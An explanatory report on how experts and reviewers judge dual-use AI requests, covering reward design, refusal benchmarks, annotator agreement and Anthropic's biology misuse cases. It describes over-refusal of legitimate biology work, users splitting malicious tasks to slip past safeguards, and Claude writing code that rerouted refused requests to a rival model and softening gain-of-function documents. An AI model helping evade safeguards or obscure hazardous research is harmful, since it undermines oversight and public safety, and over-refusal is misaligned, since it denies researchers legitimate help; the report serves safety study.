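# Dual-use requests that only experts can judge, and whether judging them prepares us to oversee AI outputs no one can check

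## What makes an AI output easy or hard to judge?

Companies that offer AI models to the public write content policies that set out what the models should decline to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides safety-related requests into categories such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic material and privacy. Each category has a specification that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). A refusal, in which the model declines to help, may be a one-line apology or may include a reason and a safer suggestion.

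Ordinary reviewers can apply most of such a policy. Anyone who reads English can recognise an insult or a blunt demand for bomb-making instructions. Dual-use requests, which are usually about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, are harder to judge. Answering one serves both legitimate work and serious harm, and judging how much harm the answer could do often takes an expert in the field, such as a virologist or a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owners' permission).

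### How ratings teach a model to refuse

Developers usually train models to refuse in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, some of them refusals. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers, human raters mark which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores new answers, and training makes the main model more likely to produce answers that score well. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for making a weapon, the model learns to refuse. In some newer variants, another AI model does part of the rating.

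This training is only as good as the ratings it uses. In the reward scheme that OpenAI used for GPT-5, described by Yuan and colleagues, every answer gets a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale. The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*, so a dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however useful it is. But if the grader cannot see the danger and gives *s* = 1, the reward is just *h*, and training favours the dangerous answer in proportion to its usefulness. The opposite mistake, scoring harmless answers as unsafe, produces over-refusal, where the model declines requests it should have answered.

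OpenAI's earlier models learned to refuse requests based on how they sounded, which worked badly for dual-use material. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that sought the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The older model o3 fully answered the one written in dry engineering language and refused the blunter one. OpenAI has since changed the test to whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This is close to the idea of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI's help than with the other means available to them.

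The change has not made models consistent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) describes tests that keep the task the same but vary the apparent intent from benign to ambiguous to malicious. A model should help fully with the benign version, help within limits with the ambiguous one, and refuse the malicious one. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task, and some reversed their decisions after a minor paraphrase.

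### Four questions about an output

Evaluability is how reliably the available judges can tell whether an AI output is good or harmful. Four questions settle most of it:

1. Can the judge understand the output?
2. Do competent judges share a standard?
3. Does the truth ever come out?
4. Can one find out safely?

This grouping is our own, not an established taxonomy, though the alignment literature discusses questions similar to the last two. The third question concerns ground truth, the fact that would show whether a judgement is right or wrong, even if no one can observe it. In a talk on supervising AI, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) described the general problem as sorting outputs into good and bad when the ground truth exists "out there somewhere" but the supervisor usually does not have access to it.

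The fourth comes from Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Griffin argues that direct feedback is often unsafe to get. Giving a patient a new drug is very informative, but if the drug fails, the patient is already dead. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the results may mislead.

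Four cases show how the answers vary.

| Case | Can the judge understand it? | Do competent judges share a standard? | Does the truth come out? | Can one find out safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur | Yes | Often not | There may be no further fact to find | Yes, by asking more people |
| A request for a weapon recipe in plain words | Yes | Yes | Rarely, but the verdict does not depend on it | No, and nobody needs to |
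| A virology troubleshooting question | Specialists only | Uncertain | Often for whether the advice works; rarely for whether it helped someone do harm | Partly, with harmless stand-ins |
| An AI-written argument that the next AI is safe | Perhaps nobody, as the arguments grow stranger | No settled one | Possibly only after release | No |

The plain weapon request is the easiest to judge, because it is out of bounds whatever the user would have done with the recipe. The safety argument is the hardest, because it fails on every column. The two cases in between are hard for quite different reasons.

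### Clashing values, missing knowledge, missing facts

Judges can disagree about a slur even when they all understand it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reanalysed HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the training portion, the three disagreed on 48.7% of posts. In the test portion, they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of these they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

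Some raters may have been careless. The dataset lets us partly check this because raters also highlighted the words behind their choice. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels on those boundary posts, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but set the boundary between labels in different places. However, with three raters per post and no information about who they were, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out that a lone dissenter made a mistake.

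Raw disagreement rates can also overstate how much annotators disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators reviewed and categorized their differences. Their original answers matched on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the item. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers as agreement when both were correct, the figure was at least 72% on every item. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, with annotators accepting that the other reading was valid. More effort doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. Beliefs and identity shape what a person finds offensive, according to the literature that *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews, and in at least one other language task disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

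Virology questions are hard to judge for a different reason, which is that few people have the necessary knowledge. If a lay reviewer and a virologist disagree about whether a laboratory suggestion would work, averaging their judgments makes no sense, because only the virologist knows. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory troubleshooting, shows how rare this knowledge is. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that do not need an image. AI companies treat the skill as relevant to risk. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists virology troubleshooting among its biological and chemical evaluations.

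The 21.1% figure measures how often experts produce the right answer. Judging an answer is a different task, quite possibly an easier one, and Leike's hopes for supervising AI depend on evaluation being easier than generation. Still, a reviewer who could not have answered the question is poorly placed to judge a fluent answer, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality may not be much better placed.

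Shared values and knowledge are sometimes not enough to judge an output. Two virologists can understand an answer, agree about what would count as serious harm, and still disagree about whether the answer would let an attacker succeed who would otherwise fail. Asking a third virologist would produce a majority but no new information about the attacker. Settling the disagreement would take evidence from an actual attempt, which in most cases never happens or is never connected to the conversation.

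These failures need different remedies, and a majority vote hides which one occurred. When values clash, someone has to decide whose standard should count. Missing knowledge requires better judges, and a missing fact requires an experiment, if a safe one exists. The vote still becomes a training label that looks like any other. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on majority labels, it matched about 80% of them on posts where raters had agreed and 58% where they had not. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the label itself is unreliable on contested posts. More worryingly, the classifier's average confidence on its mistakes at the hate/offensive boundary was 0.71. Low confidence there would at least have helped its operators find the likely mistakes.

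### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research meant to prevent catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and the harm would be vast and irreversible. Following Leike, they place research tasks on a spectrum.

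Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success. Someone can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

A fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria, can still be easy to judge. Few people could write down a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet almost anyone can check the answer. Judging is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. Random errors tend to cancel when enough people vote, but errors that most voters share remain and can be mistaken for consensus. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, so a poll of them would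 have given a confident wrong answer.

Physics recovered because researchers kept running experiments, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on experiments to correct its mistakes. They worry most about an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned system before anybody notices the error. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about the parts of alignment work that experiments or formal methods can check.

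### The claim and its rival

This report examines the claim that dual-use requests fall between the easy and hard ends, and that learning to judge them may train us for the hard end. These requests resemble the safety assessment in that ordinary reviewers cannot follow the material, experts may disagree, and the harm is rarely visible. But reviewers can still ask an expert about a virology question.

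Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that are easy for a domain expert to supervise and hard for a non-expert. Researchers treat the expert's verdict as the ground truth and measure how much a given method improves the non-expert's judgement. Dual-use requests fit this description when the experts are reliable. But the more experts disagree about a request, the more it resembles an output no one can check, and the less useful their verdict is as ground truth. Leike pointed out that this design, known as sandwiching, is also limited because at some level of AI ability no better-informed human will be available.

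The rival view is that dual-use requests belong to misuse prevention and teach little about misalignment. OpenAI's own documents treat the two subjects separately. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, listed "misaligned goals" and "harmful instructions" as separate categories of risk, each with its own mitigations. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, and the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents harm minimisation as one of five core values. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new list of risks still puts harmful instructions from users and developers in one category and failures originating with the model in another.

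*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) discusses a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone trying to get a virus past the immune system. Wybitul argues that the harm in such grey-zone requests depends on who is asking and why, which even an expert can't tell from the text, and so proposes checking users' identities and credentials. If that is right, the missing information is about the user, and getting better at vetting users doesn't help anyone evaluate an AI-written safety argument.

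Wybitul's argument covers only part of the judgement, though. Someone still has to decide which answers are sensitive enough to need a credential, and Wybitul leaves this to domain experts. They have to judge what a piece of knowledge makes possible and how often its uses are harmless or harmful. OpenAI's shift in focus from the user's intent to the content of the answer also depends on this judgement. This is the part of dual-use work that could plausibly carry over to alignment, because people are judging an output they may not fully understand, and they may never learn whether they were right.

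One difference between misuse cases and AI-written safety arguments weakens the case that judging the first prepares us to judge the second. In a misuse case, the user is the one with something to hide, and the reviewer can treat the model's answer as an honest attempt to help. A reviewer of an AI-written safety argument cannot assume that, because the system that wrote it may have its own aims. Even if it doesn't, training on human approval tends to leave behind the errors that human reviewers miss.

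## Why can't an ordinary reviewer tell whether a dual-use request is dangerous?

Suppose a user asks an AI model how to produce a particular protein in the laboratory. Biologists do this every day, so a reviewer without training in biology would probably let the request through. To judge whether that is safe, the reviewer would need to know what the protein is and whether the help would get the user past an obstacle that would otherwise stop them. The reviewer would also need to consider where else the user could get the same help, what else they have asked for, and who they are.

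Expertise settles much of the first step and very little of the last, where the answer usually lies outside the conversation.

| Step | Does it take expertise? | What the conversation may not contain |
|---|---|---|
| What does the request technically ask for? | Yes, a great deal | Usually nothing, though the clue may sit in an attached file |
| Would the answer remove a real obstacle? | Yes, preferably hands-on | The user's own skills and equipment |
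| Is the same help available elsewhere? | Partly | What rival AI models would answer |
| How does it combine with other requests? | Yes, to see how the pieces fit | The user's other sessions, accounts and AI providers |
| Who is asking, and why? | Only a little | Identity, employer, funding and purpose |

### Working through the steps

The wording of a request is a poor guide to what it asks for, because beneficial biology often involves dangerous material. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why the company had blocked so much biology on one of its strongest models. Someone who knows the field can usually identify the task despite the vocabulary.

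An ordinary reviewer will find it hard to tell whether an answer removes a real obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that the hard parts for a would-be bioterrorist are practical, such as getting materials and keeping cell cultures alive. If so, a summary of textbook virology may not help them, however alarming it looks, but a dull tip about why an experiment keeps failing could help a lot. Only someone who has done similar work is likely to know which tips matter. A tip's value also depends on who receives it, since a trained researcher may not need it and a beginner may not be able to use it.

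Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. An ordinary reviewer can check whether a paper on the topic exists, but can't easily tell whether it contains the same help the model would give. The comparison also goes out of date whenever another company releases a model, because refusing a request protects nobody if the user can get a good answer from a competitor's chatbot.

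Requests can also be harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an operator in Iran who was building malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small web-development tasks across later sessions. A buyer in Russia used Claude to get round European trade controls through price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches that each looked mundane. Even an expert in export controls who saw only one of those requests would have had no reason to object.

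That leaves the user's identity and purpose, but asking about them isn't much use, because a person who means harm can give the same answer as a vaccine researcher. Even an honest user may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them if they had asked a chatbot for help.

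### A hidden toxin and an obvious antitoxin

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models and the filters around them can tell what a biology request really involves. Fourteen subject-matter experts wrote 107 tasks, most of which came with data files for the model to inspect. The experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, and these often contain words like "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional red-team tasks, which imitate an attacker to test a defence. Each contains a hazard that a model can find only by analysing the attached data.

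Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to the full set of tasks but have published one of each kind. In the red-team example, the user wants to produce and purify a protein and asks for advice on the host organism, the genetic parts and the laboratory procedure. The message identifies the protein only by pointing to a sequence file, and the sequence encodes a toxin. In the routine example, the user names a cobra toxin and asks for 20 small proteins that would bind to it, graded by how stable and easy to produce they are. This resembles the work of developing antivenom.

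An ordinary reviewer would probably misjudge both requests, because the alarming word appears only in the legitimate one. Even a biologist might misjudge the first request after reading only the messages. To recognise the toxin, a reviewer has to open the file and work out what the sequence does, which takes expertise and time.

Even then, identifying the toxin is only the first step, because scientists often have good reasons to make toxins. Doctors use tiny doses of botulinum toxin to treat migraines, and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that the CIA once stockpiled, is now an essential tool for studying nerves. The benchmark avoids this problem because its experts wrote the red-team tasks to have clear risks and minimal research value. If a real user sent the same file, the reviewer would still need to find out who wanted the protein and why.

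Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on each of 16 configurations, which paired a model with a harness, the software that lets it open files and use tools. A refusal could come from the model or from the provider's separate filter, which can block a request before the model reasons about it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks, which were legitimate, more often than the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards.

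The two rates also rose together across configurations, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface text triggered both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because a provider that sets a low bar for blocking will refuse more of everything, whatever its filter responds to, and half of the configurations used models from one provider, Anthropic.

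The better evidence is that the filters turned away legitimate work more often than hazardous work, which a filter that detected hazards would not do. This too is partly an effect of the design, because the experts kept obvious warning words out of the red-team messages and put plenty of them in the routine tasks. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that vocabulary can badly mislead the filters, but a poor guide to how often that happens in everyday use.

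In most configurations, provider filters, which block requests before any reasoning, caused more refusals than the models did. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%. To test whether reasoning could help, Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the tasks instead of doing them. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when the same tasks were sent as ordinary requests.

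That gain is small, and it may have had a drawback, since GPT-5.5's own judgement rejected 20% of the routine tasks in one configuration. Wintermute and colleagues call their estimates preliminary, because the filters blocked so much that only a small sample of reasoned decisions remained. The exact rates are also dated, because newer Claude models have been released since Opus 4.8, the newest one in the test.

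*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) keeps the task the same and changes only the biological target, to try to keep differences in wording from affecting the comparison. Across 19 models, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the refusals came from standard templates rather than reasoning about each case.

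They also found that a model that refuses a lot doesn't necessarily refuse the right prompts. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating dual-use prompts from benign ones, but ranked only seventh for how much it refused overall.

RefusalBench, however, defines "dual-use" by a fixed rule. A prompt goes into the top risk tier if its target comes from an organism that is on an official list of dangerous agents or requires the highest level of laboratory containment, or if a protein database tags the target as a toxin. One prompt in that tier asks for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which is much the same job as the cobra antitoxin task. A model that refuses this prompt earns credit on RefusalBench for telling the tiers apart, but if it refuses the cobra task, it has blocked legitimate research by BioSecBench-Refusal's standard. A reviewer with a list of dangerous organisms can see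 what a request is about, but still has to work out what the answer would let somebody do.

Wintermute and colleagues accept that better detection wouldn't settle which requests to refuse. They describe acceptable risk as a sliding scale that depends on human values, and think that an open consumer chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard. They also doubt that a single prompt would lead to much harm, because someone trying to do damage would need many exchanges, with results from a physical laboratory in between.

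### Five cases with the account records open

Seeing a user's whole history might help reviewers, but it doesn't always show what the user intended. Anthropic's investigators couldn't establish intent in the five biology cases in the September threat report, even though they had account records and information about how the users had connected.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier is a model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and escape immune defences. This is gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. It can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The application suggested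 that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developers described to it as a fix for over-refusal. It also edited the chikungunya project's research documents, which by then described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. That description could have misled even a specialist who relied on it.

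In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Research like this might help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. The researcher worked at a credible institution but connected through US servers, using a privacy-focused email provider and an automatically generated username. Because safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, all the exchanges took place on its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

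In the third case, an apparent single user was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application proposed to study how removing a gene weakens an orthopoxvirus, a member of the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous.

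The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom components and a system for optimising them. The declared goal was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components had paralysing effects. Another researcher redesigned a range of toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Both projects went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds.

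Anthropic writes of the scientists in these cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," referring to the chikungunya work. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from places where it is not available, a violation that investigators could show whatever the purpose of the research.

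The most suspicious thing about these users was how hard they worked to get around Anthropic's controls, but that could have an innocent explanation too. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists might simply want the most powerful tools for their research and careers. Another expert told Gounder that the cases could be legitimate researchers getting round geographic blocks. Koblentz would want to look at the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence that their country has an active weapons programme. Little of this is likely to appear in a chat, and some of it may be available only to an intelligence service.

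Other specialists were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Koblentz thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. This seems right, because the published facts could be explained with or without such a programme.

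Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that therefore "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." It favours limiting such capabilities to vetted users, as it does through the Life Sciences Verification Program mentioned in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cases support the point about classifiers, at least for research whose good and bad uses need the same answer. They offer less support for vetting. The bird flu researcher seems to have had a real institution, and in the chikungunya case the institution's identity raised the alarm but didn't reveal what the research was for.

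Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and many scientific details, partly because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified." *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes a similar complaint about a separate Anthropic assessment of a model's chemical and biological risks, and calls for independent third parties to verify the key claims.

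The cases are also unrepresentative, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic didn't say how many, as Gounder points out. People outside the company therefore can't tell from this how often it finds something worrying.

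### Is safety a property of the model?

This problem follows from an argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2024. They hold that, with a few exceptions, safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on the context of its use, and an attacker can hide that context from the model.

Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email tries to get the recipient to click on a link or open an attachment. Only the linked page or the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees either. The only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails.

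They say much the same about bioterrorism. Most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. For most other misuse, they conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, as email scanners are for phishing.

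The venom atlas and the poxvirus grant fit this argument well. Both were plausible science, and the requests could have read the same if the purpose had been hostile. The hidden toxin in BioSecBench-Refusal fits less well, because closer analysis of a file attached to the request could reveal it without more information about the user.

Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful about investigating accounts after the fact. They wrote that an analyst has hundreds of queries to examine instead of one, and may be able to use an actual attack as evidence of intent. Anthropic's investigators learned things that no single request would have revealed, such as the rerouting of requests to a rival model. But thousands of messages from the bird flu researcher did not establish what the work was for.

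One reason is that there was no attack to connect with the account. The optimism may be justified for phishing or disinformation, whose results soon appear in public, but a secret weapons programme might produce no such evidence until far too late. The argument also depends on records being more useful than these were. The relay's account mixed the work of more than a dozen customers, and the chikungunya platform sent traffic through a service that retained no data.

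Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model level. The bird flu case supports this, because how much help a model can give is a property of the model, even if the resulting harm is not. Anthropic did not know the researcher's purpose, but by blocking such work on its stronger models, it left the researcher with models that could not do expert-level biology.

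This matters more than it did in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor could say information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet. Anthropic now says its model Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

So a company can block a whole class of requests without knowing anyone's intent, if it is willing to turn away legitimate users. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly consider refusing all nudes a worthwhile trade-off, because a model can't determine whether the person in a sexual image has consented. Anthropic made this kind of trade when it launched Fable 5, deliberately blocking almost all biology queries and passing them to a less capable model.

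The block hindered a lot of legitimate work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records refusals of standard rare-disease cases and medical board exam questions, although an outside test could not establish whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, which reduced diverted biology queries by about 85% in its own tests, but it continued to block professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

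Someone still has to draw the boundary, and Wybitul leaves that to domain experts. They can form an opinion from the content alone about what an answer makes possible, but that opinion will only be as good as their sense of what actually stops people from succeeding.

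## Do domain experts agree with one another?

Researchers have reported anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none when measuring whether domain experts agree on which answers are too dangerous for the public. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and cases they gave the experts. Experts agree closely when they apply a simple written rule or score how usable a set of instructions is, but they agree less about what to do with the result.

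### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. Suppose two experts label the same 100 requests:

| | Expert B restricts | Expert B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A restricts | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Expert A allows | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 70 requests, so raw agreement is 70%. That sounds respectable, but they would agree on about half the requests without reading any of them. Each expert restricts 45% and allows 55%. If they handed out those labels at random, they would both restrict 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the requests and both allow 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%, so chance agreement is 50.5%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by dividing the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

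κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a widely used convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and values from 0.81 as "almost perfect".

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare, as "restrict" would be for ordinary chatbot traffic. Suppose two experts review 100 requests. They both allow 92, both restrict 2, and disagree on the other 6, with each expert restricting 3 of those. Raw agreement is 94%, even though they agree on only 2 of the 8 requests that at least one of them would restrict. Kappa is only 0.37, because two experts who each restricted 5 requests at random would agree 90.5% of the time.

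When judges use an ordered scale, researchers often report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The common quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between the raters or random error. One common guideline treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor and 0.75 or more as excellent. Because the ICC is a share, it depends on how much the items differ as well as on the raters. Experts who typically differ by five points will get a high ICC on a mixture of harmless and alarming answers, but a low one on answers that are all about equally bad.

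### Applying a rule and making a judgement

The highest figure comes from *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,400 hazardous science questions. A committee of three AI models graded the severity of each question from 1 to 5. As a check, domain experts graded a sample of 360 questions with the same rubric. The experts' and the committee's grades matched exactly on 91% of the sample and never differed by more than one level, and the weighted kappa was 0.96.

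The rubric left the graders little to decide. They identified how strictly existing regulations control the substance or activity, then rated the question's purpose on a four-step scale from defence to weaponisation. A table converted those two ratings into a severity level. Li and colleagues call this rule application rather than subjective judgement. The 0.96 compares models with experts, so it doesn't show how closely the experts matched one another. The rubric also works only when a question reveals its purpose, and a user with something to hide would avoid asking such a question.

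Official rules on dual-use research are harder to apply, because they ask reviewers to make predictions. US policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines partly by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, asked three people with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology to decide which of 22 virus papers met the definition. They agreed that nine did and six did not, and they split on seven. Counting every pair of evaluators, that works out at 79% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.57. (The published table lists one paper twice, once as unanimous and once as split, so the counts may be slightly off.)

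The evaluators might have agreed less if they had worked fully independently. The most experienced of the three wrote an assessment first, and the other two then said whether they agreed. They also judged finished papers, while a funder has to decide from a proposal. In one of the split cases, the experiment had not made the virus more dangerous, but the lead evaluator thought the researchers had expected it to. The verdict in such a case depends on whether reviewers judge the expectation or the result, and more knowledge of virology won't help them choose.

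Li and colleagues also asked people to judge how harmful an AI model's answer was, which can't be looked up in a table. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rated each of 173 answers, spending about an hour and a half per answer. They scored whether someone could carry out the instructions and how much the answer added to what is publicly available, then gave a single rating for overall harm. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two raters), was 0.811 and 0.768 on the two narrow scales but only 0.568 on overall harm.

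Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in weighting. One expert may worry more about detailed instructions for something minor, and another about a sketchy plan for something terrible. That is plausible, but the overall scale was also less well defined. Each level of the narrow scales came with a description, while the overall scale had little more than labels such as "minor harm" and "moderate harm". Some of the disagreement may have been about what those labels meant. Agreement among the experts rose to 0.832 on a composite of the narrow scores, but that figure overstates their agreement because the formula multiplies every rater's score by the same severity level for the question.

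A shared rubric can help experts agree a lot more, but it has to settle the points on which they differ. The rubric in one study of mental-health advice, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), did not. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four AI models on eight qualities. Every point on the scales had a written description, and the psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes beforehand. Agreement was still poor throughout, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) from 0.087 to 0.295.

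The psychiatrists agreed least about how well the answers made clear the limits of an AI's role. Of 170 answers that one psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5, another scored 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the harsher rater gave high marks only if the AI reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more generous one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy. Averaging their scores would give those 163 answers a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

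Like the disputes over offensive posts, this disagreement was about which standard to apply, so clearer wording could settle it only after someone had chosen one. Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different specialities and approaches, so another three might have agreed more.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes could be most serious. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points on the five-point scale for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with a low of 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their own figure for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and the attention disorder is unlikely to be chance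 (p = 0.022), but at about a seventh of a point it is fairly small, and less striking than the broader finding that the psychiatrists disagreed about nearly everything.

### Clear cases and edge cases

Three experts in chemical and biological safety agreed with one another much more closely than the psychiatrists did. For *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they scored 50 conversations and 50 single answers from 0 to 100, without knowing which model had written them. In each conversation, an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous help over five rounds, and the experts scored how well the model resisted. They scored the single answers on how much practical use the content would be to somebody who meant harm. The ICCs were 0.912 for the conversations and 0.853 for the answers, both excellent.

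One expert scored the conversations roughly ten points lower on average than the other two did, and the answers seven to ten points lower. Jin and colleagues call this expert stricter, but on the scale for answers a low score means the answer is less dangerous. The gap looks more like a habit of marking low than caution about risk. That kind of disagreement is easy to correct once someone notices it.

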